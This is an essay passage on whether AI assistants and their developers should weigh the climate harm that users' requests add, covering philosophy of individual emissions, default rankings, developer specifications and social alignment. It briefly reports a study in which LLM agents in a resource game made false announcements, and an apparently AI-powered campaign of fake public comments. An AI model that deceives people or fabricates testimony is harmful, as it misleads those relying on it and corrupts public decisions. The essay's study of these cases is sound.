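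These results seem to conflict with the collective-risk experiments, in which people who delegated to artificial agents cooperated more. The difference may come from how much the instructions make people spell out. Someone who must decide in advance what her agent will contribute in each round has to think about that contribution, while someone who sets a dial to profit does not have to think about the false report. If that is right, an assistant that asks "Shall I leave the emissions out of the comparison?" would lead the same users to different choices than one that offers a setting called "best value".

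### False statements and false witnesses

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) looked for dishonesty in a game about a shared environment. Twenty agents, all copies of GPT-5 mini, built industry, renewable energy and armies for up to 40 rounds, and attacked their neighbours to take their industry. Polluting industry used up a common biosphere, as did armies beyond what an agent's renewable energy could offset. If the biosphere ran out, everyone lost. In some runs agents announced whom they would attack next, and the researchers counted an announcement as a lie if the agent then did something else.

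By this measure, 44 per cent of announcements were false when nobody had given the agents permission to lie, and 65 per cent when the prompt allowed it. These figures are little evidence of how often agents would lie about the climate, because the false statements concerned attacks. An agent that announced an attack and then changed its mind was also counted as lying, while promises of peace followed by an attack made up no more than about 2 per cent of announcements. The biosphere did slightly better when lying was allowed, with 46 per cent of it left at the end instead of 40, or 61 instead of 54 when agents could see who had been truthful before.

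Bhandary and colleagues told some groups of agents how much of the biosphere remained. In runs that started with plenty, the informed agents used more of it and ended with 57 per cent, against 73 per cent for uninformed agents. The paper's abstract describes the effect of this information as favourable, but the detailed results show the reverse for these runs, though there were only five in each condition. The researchers had also told all the agents that renewable energy could restore the biosphere, when in fact it only slowed the loss. They modelled this deception on greenwashing, misleading claims about environmental benefits. Knowing that the stock was still large, and believing that it could be repaired, may have made restraint seem unnecessary to the informed agents.

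A clean air dispute in Southern California comes closer to false witness in the ordinary sense. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District voted 7 to 5 against rules that would have encouraged people to replace gas heaters with electric heat pumps. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules. A *Los Angeles Times* investigation (republished by GovTech) used public records to trace the comments to CiviClick, a company that sells an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns. Agency staff confirmed the finding.

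It is much less certain how many of the named senders had agreed to take part. When staff contacted a sample of them, at least three said that they had not written to the agency or knew nothing of the message, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026). Nobody can estimate a total from those three without knowing the size of the sample. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Did Fake Comments Sink SoCal Clean Heat Rules?* describes the campaign as tied to industry, while the advocates say that its funders remain unknown. Planning Magazine is more cautious about the role of AI, writing that a platform "may have helped generate" the emails. Nobody has shown that the comments decided the vote.

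A company that asks real supporters to sign a letter it drafted is lobbying in a familiar way. If it signs for people who never agreed, it gives the board false evidence of what residents think. Officials who learn to distrust mass comments may discount genuine ones too. That would hurt the 100 households in the earlier example, who were able to write because their assistants made it easy.

### When a conversation removes an excuse

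The same technology can also take excuses away, and the best evidence for this concerns unreasonable doubt. In experiments that Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in 2024, about 2,000 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds. The model responded to the specific evidence each person gave. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

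Those conversations covered conspiracy theories in general. Kaiping Chen, Anqi Shao and colleagues studied conversations about climate change between GPT-3 and more than 3,000 people. Participants who doubted climate change, or the case for acting on it, liked the conversation less than others did, but their attitudes moved further towards supporting climate action. The researchers measured attitudes straight after the chat, so the result does not show how long the change lasted or whether anyone behaved differently. In the experiment with letters from 2050, parents felt more concern for future people but did not become detectably more willing to support climate policy or donate.

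That is not a reason to dismiss the evidence on doubt. A person who thinks warming is a hoax has no reason to act on it, and a patient conversation that answers her objections may change her mind when a leaflet can't. But only some of the strategies Gardiner describes depend on false beliefs about the climate, and the pleasing answer to Anna contained no false statements.

It also matters who gives the instructions. In the conspiracy experiments, researchers told the model to argue against what the participant believed. A sceptic at home who asks an obedient assistant for the strongest case against climate science will get arguments for what she already believes, and she may rate the answer highly.

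### Complacency without a motive

The philosopher Marten Kaas applied Gardiner's metaphor to AI itself in *The perfect technological storm*. He thinks three problems converge when machines take over decisions that call for human judgement. People cannot see how the machine reached its answer. They trust it more than they should, a tendency psychologists call *automation bias*. When something goes wrong, it is hard to say who is responsible. Together these problems make people vulnerable to *moral complacency*, in which they give up responsibility for decisions a machine helped to make.

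The council with the sea wall could face all three problems at once. Its assistant reports that the wall does not pay off, without mentioning the discount rate. The councillors trust the result because a computer calculated it. If the town floods 40 years later, the councillors can blame the assistant, its developer can blame the council's vague question, and the government can point to its own official guidance.

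Gardiner also lists complacency, but he and Kaas trace corruption to different sources. Gardiner traces it to the problem itself, which is complicated and harms people who cannot object, so the living have something to gain by reasoning badly. Kaas traces it to the tool. A complacent person need not gain anything, and she may never meet a bad argument, because she has stopped looking at arguments. Kaas's storm could therefore arise in medicine or hiring, where the people harmed are alive and can sue.

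The two cases also call for different remedies. If the councillors are merely complacent, an assistant that states its discount rate and asks them to confirm it may be enough to make them think again. If they wanted the wall rejected, they will find 5 per cent reasonable and confirm it.

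## Should an assistant weigh the small harm that each request adds?

Anna's first reason for flying was that her share of the world's yearly emissions is only one part in ten billion. Some philosophers think this is a good argument. If they are right, an assistant that books her flight without mentioning the climate leaves out nothing morally important.

### One Sunday drive

In *It's Not My Fault*, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) asked whether it is wrong to drive a gas-guzzling car on a Sunday afternoon just for fun. He considered moral principles that might condemn the drive, including the principle that we must not harm others, and concluded that no defensible one shows that individuals have to cut their emissions. He admits that the drive feels wrong to him and that staying at home might be morally better. He also thinks governments must act on climate change.

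Much of the argument depends on a test of causation that *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility* (2016), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, applies to a flood. On this test, one person's act is causally responsible for a harm only if it is both necessary and sufficient for it. Suppose a flood made worse by climate change injures someone 35 years from now. Anna's drive was not necessary, because the flood would have come without it, and it was not sufficient, because her exhaust fumes alone could not have caused the flood. The same is true of every other driver, so by this test nobody's driving harmed the injured person.

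That result is a reason to doubt the test. If twelve people push a parked car into a lake and six could have done it, no single push was necessary or sufficient, yet the owner may reasonably blame all twelve. A defender of the test could answer that the twelve act together and mean to sink the car, whereas drivers have no common plan. This difference is real, and the drivers' lack of a common plan is what Gardiner means by fragmentation of agency.

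Shelly Kagan and John Broome reply to the argument by considering the harm an act can be expected to do, rather than the harm anyone can trace to it. Suppose that each time the world emits another million tonnes, the sea tops one more wall and does €300 million of damage, and that nobody knows how close the next flood is. Anna's 4 tonnes then have a 4 in a million chance of triggering it, which makes their expected damage €1,200. Her flights will almost certainly do no damage, but on average they do exactly her share.

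Critics of this reasoning point out that some systems have slack. An airline may ignore small changes in demand, so one passenger who stays at home may have far less than an average chance of causing a flight to be cancelled. This is a good objection for flights, but it doesn't apply to the Sunday driver, because her car burns fuel only if she drives it, and warming rises roughly in proportion to the total carbon dioxide emitted.

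Broome accepts that nobody can connect a particular death with a particular car trip. He still holds that every emission causes expected harm, and that people should therefore bring their own emissions to zero, by offsetting if necessary.

In 2011 the philosopher John Nolt estimated the harm done by an average American's emissions. An average American accounts for about one two-billionth of current and near-term emissions. If those emissions cause four billion people to suffer seriously or die over the next thousand years, each American's share is two people. Nolt offered this as a rough figure, and it depends heavily on the assumed four billion.

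Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, calculated only how many more people would die from heat and cold between 2020 and 2100 if the world emitted one more tonne of carbon dioxide in 2020. He added these deaths to a standard economic model of the climate. His central estimate was 0.000226 deaths, or one for every 4,434 tonnes. The average American emits 1,276 tonnes in a lifetime, which on this estimate causes 0.29 deaths.

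This figure may be too low because it leaves out deaths from floods, storms and hunger, and every death after 2100. It may also be too high because it assumes that the world warms by 4.1 °C by the end of the century, which is more than most current projections. If warming stops at 2.4 °C, Bressler's estimate falls to one death for every 9,318 tonnes, because each extra fraction of a degree kills more people in a hotter world. The low end of his range is below zero in both scenarios, so an extra tonne could conceivably save lives, presumably because milder winters would prevent some deaths.

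The timing of these deaths fits Gardiner's account of harm spread over time. A million tonnes emitted in 2020 cause about 5 deaths between 2046 and 2050 but about 40 between 2096 and 2100.

### Twelve million answers

An assistant answers many people besides Anna. Suppose one has 1.2 billion weekly users and 1 per cent of them ask it to plan one trip a year, which makes 12 million trips. Its developer could have it list the lowest-emission option first whenever the user has not said what matters to her. If this changed 2 per cent of the trips and each change saved half a tonne of carbon dioxide, the total saving would be 120,000 tonnes a year. All four inputs are assumptions, chosen to be modest, and the total is proportional to each.

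| Case | Tonnes saved a year | Deaths avoided by 2100, if warming reaches 4.1 °C | Deaths avoided by 2100, if warming reaches 2.4 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs as stated | 120,000 | 27 | 13 |
| Default changes only 0.2% of trips | 12,000 | 3 | 1 |
| Default changes 10% of trips | 600,000 | 135 | 64 |
| Airlines fill half of the freed seats | 60,000 | 14 | 6 |

The table understates the uncertainty in the death rate. With Bressler's low and high estimates for the 4.1 °C path, the result in the first row ranges from 20 additional deaths to 81 fewer.

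Each answer's effect is negligible. Listing the train first saves an average of 10 kilograms of emissions per answer, because only one user in fifty changes her plans. At Bressler's central rate, that prevents one death for every 440,000 answers. Nobody could reproach an assistant for how it ordered one answer, or detect the effect.

Unlike the assistant's individual users, the developer chooses the default once for all 12 million trips. Anna's chance of preventing a death by taking the train is about 1 in 9,000, but the developer can expect its choice to change the number of deaths. It also cannot avoid choosing, because the options have to appear in some order, and listing the cheapest first is a choice too.

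Sinnott-Armstrong's test excuses large emitters as well as small ones. The 120,000 tonnes are about three millionths of what the world emits in a year, and any particular flood would happen without them. It would also happen without the emissions of an average American coal-fired power station, yet Bressler links a single year of those emissions to 904 deaths. Anyone who uses the test to excuse the developer has to excuse the power station too, and most people would take that as a reason to drop the test.

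For someone who reasons about expected harm, the 12 million trips matter exactly 12 million times as much as one. But at that scale, reducing the harm takes less effort per trip. Anna would need an evening to compare the emissions of her options, and she may reasonably think the saving isn't worth it. A small team at the developer can do that work once for everybody.

This partly reverses the fragmentation of agency. The 12 million travellers have no common structure, and none of them can count on the others. The default gives them that structure without a treaty or anyone having to persuade them. The developer can also measure what happened, and a journalist or regulator can ask it why it chose that default.

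The reversal is only partial. Travellers can still choose the flight, several developers compete for them, and most emissions never involve an assistant. A handful of companies could agree much more easily than 12 million travellers could. But the travellers have not appointed the companies to act for them, so an agent able to act for the group would exist before any institution had authorised it.

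Simulations give some idea of how much a single shared default could matter. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, wrote 43,200 short cases in which one person helps or refuses to help another, and asked 21 models whether the first person deserved a good or a bad reputation. Almost all the models agreed about people who deal with somebody of good standing, but they disagreed about someone who refuses to help a person of bad standing.

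Pires and colleagues then simulated a population in which everyone judged others by a single rule and people copied whoever did best. Under a rule that counts refusing to help bad people as good and helping them as bad, cooperation reached about 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. It reached 0.51 under a rule based only on whether a person helped, and 0.24 under the strictest rule, which counts anyone who deals with a bad person as bad. A user who asked her assistant whether her neighbour had behaved badly would see nothing alarming in a judgement made under any of these rules, even though they led to very different levels of cooperation across the population.

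The best default also depended on whether everyone had the same information about reputations. The rule used by Llama 3.3 70B did best when they did, but cooperation under it fell almost to nothing when people formed private opinions. These results assume that a whole population relies on one model, so they show the most that a default could do.

### The electricity that answers use

Running an assistant also causes emissions. Google estimated in 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini app uses 0.24 watt-hours. If the grid emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, that is about a tenth of a gram, so one changed trip saves as much as roughly five million such prompts emit. An assistant that spends an hour comparing bookings uses far more electricity than a median prompt, and use across all users adds up. For any single request about travel, though, the choice of trip affects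 emissions much more than the computing does.

### What developers have written down

Two leading developers publish documents on how their models should treat requests that might hurt others. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists preventing serious harm "to users or others" among its goals, alongside empowering users and developers. The model should follow instructions except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safer answer. The rules that nobody can override mostly forbid it to contribute to catastrophic risks, cause direct physical harm to people, break laws or undermine the order of priority among instructions.

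A holiday flight falls under none of these. Climate change could be catastrophic, but one flight adds almost nothing to it, and the physical harm is indirect. The rules apply to each request separately, so they tend not to cover harm that is serious only in total.

OpenAI last updated the document in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the main changes concerned teenagers, false premises in users' questions, outdated guidance for older models and clarity about what the assistant can do. None concerned harm to third parties.

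OpenAI also explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) why it does not ask its models to weigh the public good. The company describes benefiting humanity as its own goal, not one that the models should pursue autonomously. It says that training them to decide which instructions to obey based on its view of what is good for society would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In one of the post's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should provide the plan, and first asking the user to justify the business ethically counts as a violation.

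OpenAI's rule on side effects could in principle cover emissions, but it would be a stretch to read it as a climate policy. The company wants models that act on a user's behalf to control side effects, for instance by preferring reversible actions and keeping what they do in proportion to the goal. Warming that lasts for centuries is effectively irreversible, but OpenAI's examples of actions that are hard to undo are sending an email and deleting a file.

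Anthropic relies more on judgement in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It wants Claude to weigh the benefits of helping against harms to third parties and society, considering how likely and severe a harm is, how many people it affects, and whether it would happen anyway. These considerations conflict for climate change, because it harms a very large number of people but one answer makes almost no difference to that harm.

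Anthropic also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best response to all of them, as if setting a policy. This is mainly useful for requests that most people make innocently but a few would misuse. Applied to travel, it would lead Claude to consider all 12 million trips together. But Anthropic does not want Claude to moralise at people who have not asked for ethical guidance, and it limits how far Claude should go to prevent harms it has not been asked to address. The constitution therefore gives Claude a reason to consider the total harm and a reason not to mention it, and it is unclear which should take priority when someone asks for help planning a week in the sun.

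Models also don't always follow their published rules. OpenAI found that its models' rates of compliance with the *Model Spec* were 72 per cent for GPT-4o, 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 per cent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover all the rules together.

The green attitudes that Kunkel and colleagues found in most models are weak evidence of what assistants do about emissions when nobody asks, because a model can give green answers to a questionnaire and still sort flights by price. Researchers could test this directly by sending several assistants the same few hundred travel, heating and shopping requests with no mention of the climate, then counting how often each one mentions a lower-emission option and how often it puts that option first. Putting a low-emission option at the top for half of the requests would show how many users change their minds, a share that the illustration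 assumes is 2 per cent.

### The request with a large harm behind it

One request from a company can add far more harm than one from a traveller. Suppose an oil company asks its assistant to improve the drilling plan for a field that produces 100,000 barrels a day, and the new plan raises output by 1 per cent. Burning a barrel releases roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the extra oil releases about 146,000 tonnes a year, more than the default would save on 12 million trips.

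Oil companies have used data analysis and machine learning in this way for years. In 2019 ExxonMobil announced that Microsoft's technology could help it raise output in the Permian Basin, the large oil region in Texas and New Mexico, by as much as 50,000 barrels of oil equivalent a day by 2025. If all of that were oil, burning it would release about 7.3 million tonnes a year, about sixty times the saving from the trips. The production figure was a forecast by companies with a reason to make their partnership sound productive, and it concerned cloud computing and data tools that predate current assistants. It does show how much extra output a producer thought better analysis could bring.

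Extra oil from one field replaces some oil that others would have sold. Even if four-fifths of the extra oil did this, the increase forecast for the Permian would still add about 1.5 million tonnes of emissions a year, twelve times the saving from the trips. The same kind of analysis can find leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, so an assistant that refused all work for oil companies would also refuse work that reduces emissions.

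Drilling for oil is lawful in most places, as making cigarettes is. The tobacco example suggests that an assistant following OpenAI's rules would write the drilling plan without comment. That seems right as a matter of manners, since an engineer doesn't need a reminder that the oil will be burned. But it means that the developers' rules restrict the assistant least in the cases where a single request adds the most harm. The argument that each request adds only negligible harm doesn't apply here. If the assistant should still help, it must be for another reason, such as respect for lawful business or the expectation that another supplier would do the work.

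### Serving the user and serving everyone

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, distinguish direct from social alignment. An AI system has *direct alignment* if it pursues goals consistent with those of whoever operates it, even if this harms others. It has *social alignment* if it pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. An obedient assistant is directly aligned by definition, but it is socially aligned only as far as its user's goals are consistent with society's.

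They illustrate the difference with Mark, who builds a system that recommends posts to keep people on a social network longer, and political polarisation rises as a result. If this dismays Mark, the system isn't doing what he wants, because he gave it too narrow a goal. If he learns of the effect and carries on, the system is doing what he wants and the failure is a social one. A developer that doesn't know its default raises emissions resembles the dismayed Mark, but it can't claim to be surprised once it has added up the effect over 12 million trips.

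Korinek and Balwit want social alignment to count harm at its proper weight, which does not mean reducing every harm to zero. At the German Environment Agency's €300 a tonne, half a tonne costs other people €150. If the train would cost Anna €200 in extra fares and lost time, a simple sum of everybody's gains and losses favours the flight. If it would cost her €100, the sum favours the train. A rule that puts the worst-off person first could reverse the first result, because Anna is probably far richer than the farmer whose field floods. Economists use both kinds of rule, and the idea of social alignment does not specify which to use.

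Working out what society wants is harder still. Korinek and Balwit accept that nobody can combine everyone's preferences into one complete ranking, and propose using the part on which people broadly agree. Most people might agree, for example, that option A is better than both B and C without agreeing on how B compares with C. An assistant should respect the agreed part, and people may have to settle the rest politically.

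If two trips cost the same, take the same time and suit the user equally well, hardly anyone thinks the assistant should pick the one that emits more. Once the cleaner trip costs €50 more or takes two hours longer, people disagree. Social alignment based on what people agree on would therefore justify using emissions to break ties, and little beyond that. A default that only breaks ties would change fewer than 2 per cent of trips, perhaps far fewer.

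The proposal has a gap where Gardiner would look for one. Its definition of social alignment counts everyone a system affects, including people living in 2126, but its procedure for finding out what society wants relies on agreement among people alive today. Korinek and Balwit also expect agreement to weaken as groups get larger, so a town will agree on more than a country, and a country on more than the world. Climate change needs global agreement, which on their view is the weakest.

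### Why developers might stay out of it

The case for weighing the harm is that the developer knows about it and can easily prevent it. Three objections of varying strength deserve a serious answer.

The objection from autonomy is that a person who asks for help with a holiday has not asked for an opinion on it. She may have reasons she hasn't mentioned, such as a bad back or a dying parent. She also can't know what an assistant has moved down the list, whether for her own good or anybody else's. This objection is strong against an assistant that hides the cheap flight or falsely says it has sold out. It is much weaker against one that shows all the options but lists a different one first, because the user only has to scroll a little further. But if a traveller trusts her assistant to book without showing her a list, its ranking determines which flight she gets.

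The objection from power is about who does the weighing. If one company gives a billion people its own view of how much the climate matters, it gains an influence no newspaper or church has had. Korinek and Balwit accept that a perfect altruist in charge of an AI system would solve the social alignment problem, but say that as soon as the altruist misjudges what society wants, or society changes its mind, "the supposed altruist would become a dictator". Most of us would worry if an assistant steered people towards more flying because its developer sold advertising to airlines, and a developer uses the same power when its assistant steers them towards trains.

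This objection is the most serious of the three, but it favours silence less clearly than it seems to, because a default that ignores emissions also comes from one company and reaches a billion people. The objection supports defaults that the public can inspect and criticise, and that rest on more than the developer's conviction. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) argue for this in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*. They want assistants to respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society according to principles that society reaches through fair deliberation and that include its laws and norms.

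An assistant that weighed small harms would also have to decide where to stop. Meat, cheap clothes and lawn fertiliser all do small harms to others. An assistant that raised each of them would be too tiresome to use, and one that raised only carbon dioxide would need a reason for the choice. One possible reason is the size of the total harm. Another is that later generations can't complain about the harm done to them, whereas a neighbour who dislikes the smell of the fertiliser can.

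The third objection is that users will leave for a more compliant rival. OpenAI relies on this kind of pressure to protect users: it lets companies that build on its models set most of their own rules because it expects those that restrict their customers too much to lose them. This pressure is sensible when a rule hurts customers for no good reason, but it works just as well against a rule that protects other people, because flooded farmers are not customers who can leave. The copying of assistants that contribute less in shared games could push in the same direction.

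If 3 per cent of travellers left for a rival because the assistant listed trains first, the saving would fall from 120,000 to about 116,000 tonnes. It would probably fall by less, since most of those who left would have booked the flight anyway. Losing users would therefore do little to reduce the climate benefit, but it would greatly reduce the revenue of the developer, who decides whether to list trains first.

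The objection is much stronger with the oil company. A firm that is refused can take the same surveys to a competitor that afternoon and drill the well anyway, so one developer's refusal would prevent no emissions. Refusing might still matter to employees who don't want to take part, but their reason would concern their own conduct rather than the climate.

Competition is easier to deal with when one rule binds every developer. Korinek and Balwit think it increasingly desirable for society to impose norms directly on AI systems, as well as on the people who operate them. They give the example of lending, where it is easier to check one algorithm for bias than many loan officers. A rule that every assistant must show a trip's emissions beside its price would also be easy to check. No developer would lose users to rivals by following it, because the rivals would have to follow it too.

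### Ways to count the harm without lecturing anyone

Between ignoring emissions and refusing requests, developers have several options, and they don't suit the same cases.

*Disclosure* means telling the user about the harm and leaving the decision to her. The assistant could write that the train takes three hours longer and saves half a tonne of carbon dioxide, and then book whichever she chooses. The carbon saving is a fact about the trip, like the price, unlike the ethical questions that OpenAI rules out in the tobacco example. Disclosure respects autonomy better than silence does, since users who care can act on the information and others can ignore it. Its effect depends on how many people care enough to act, and the letters from 2050 give little reason to expect a large one. It would not affect the oil company, which already knows about the harm.

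Neutral defaults are hard to design because sorting by price favours people who care about money, while sorting by time favours those in a hurry. The most neutral option is probably to show the user the cheapest, fastest and lowest-emission trips together and ask which matters most. This takes a few seconds and lets her decide. An agent that books without asking can't do this, so it still needs a rule for breaking ties.

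An *opt-in* is a setting with which the user tells the assistant once that she wants emissions counted, and perhaps at what price per tonne. Nobody can object that the company imposes its values, and the assistant still follows the user's instructions. But few people change settings. If one traveller in twenty turned it on, two in five of those would have to change their trip to match the 240,000 changes in the illustration. An opt-in's advantage over a default is that it records a considered wish. If a parent turned it on in January, it would still apply in July, when the cheap flights appear.

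A developer could also leave the weighing to the model, case by case, but Pires and colleagues found a reason for caution. They told models to consider what would happen if everyone followed the rule they were applying, which is close to asking an assistant to add up its own effects. Two models moved towards the strict rule under which cooperation was lowest in the simulations, and one of those, Llama 3.1 8B, gave everybody a bad reputation whatever they did. Two others moved towards judging people only by whether they helped. Telling a model that its goal was to maximise cooperation worked more consistently. A developer that wants emissions to count would probably do better to decide how, and publish that decision, than to tell the model to consider the combined effect of its answers.

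*Deference to law* means that the assistant follows the law and leaves everything else to its user. It answers the objection from power, because legislatures have a better claim than companies to decide how much the climate matters. It can also be effective if the law puts a price on carbon. At the European Union's average permit price of €73 a tonne in 2025, a trip that emits half a tonne costs about €37 more. An assistant that considers only its user's budget will then account for the harm in every comparison without mentioning ethics, and more thoroughly than a tired human would. The carbon price also affects the oil company, because its customers buy less. Korinek and Balwit note that taxes suit activities that are harmful only in excess, and that governments can pass the revenue on to the people harmed, although most of those people live in other countries or later centuries.

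Deferring to the law works only as well as the law does. The European carbon price covers flights between European countries and, for now, leaves out most long-haul flights to the rest of the world. It applies to the first leg of a trip from Berlin to New York via Paris, but to no part of the same trip via Istanbul. A human traveller would hardly notice the difference, while an assistant looking for the lowest fare will find it every time and book the detour.
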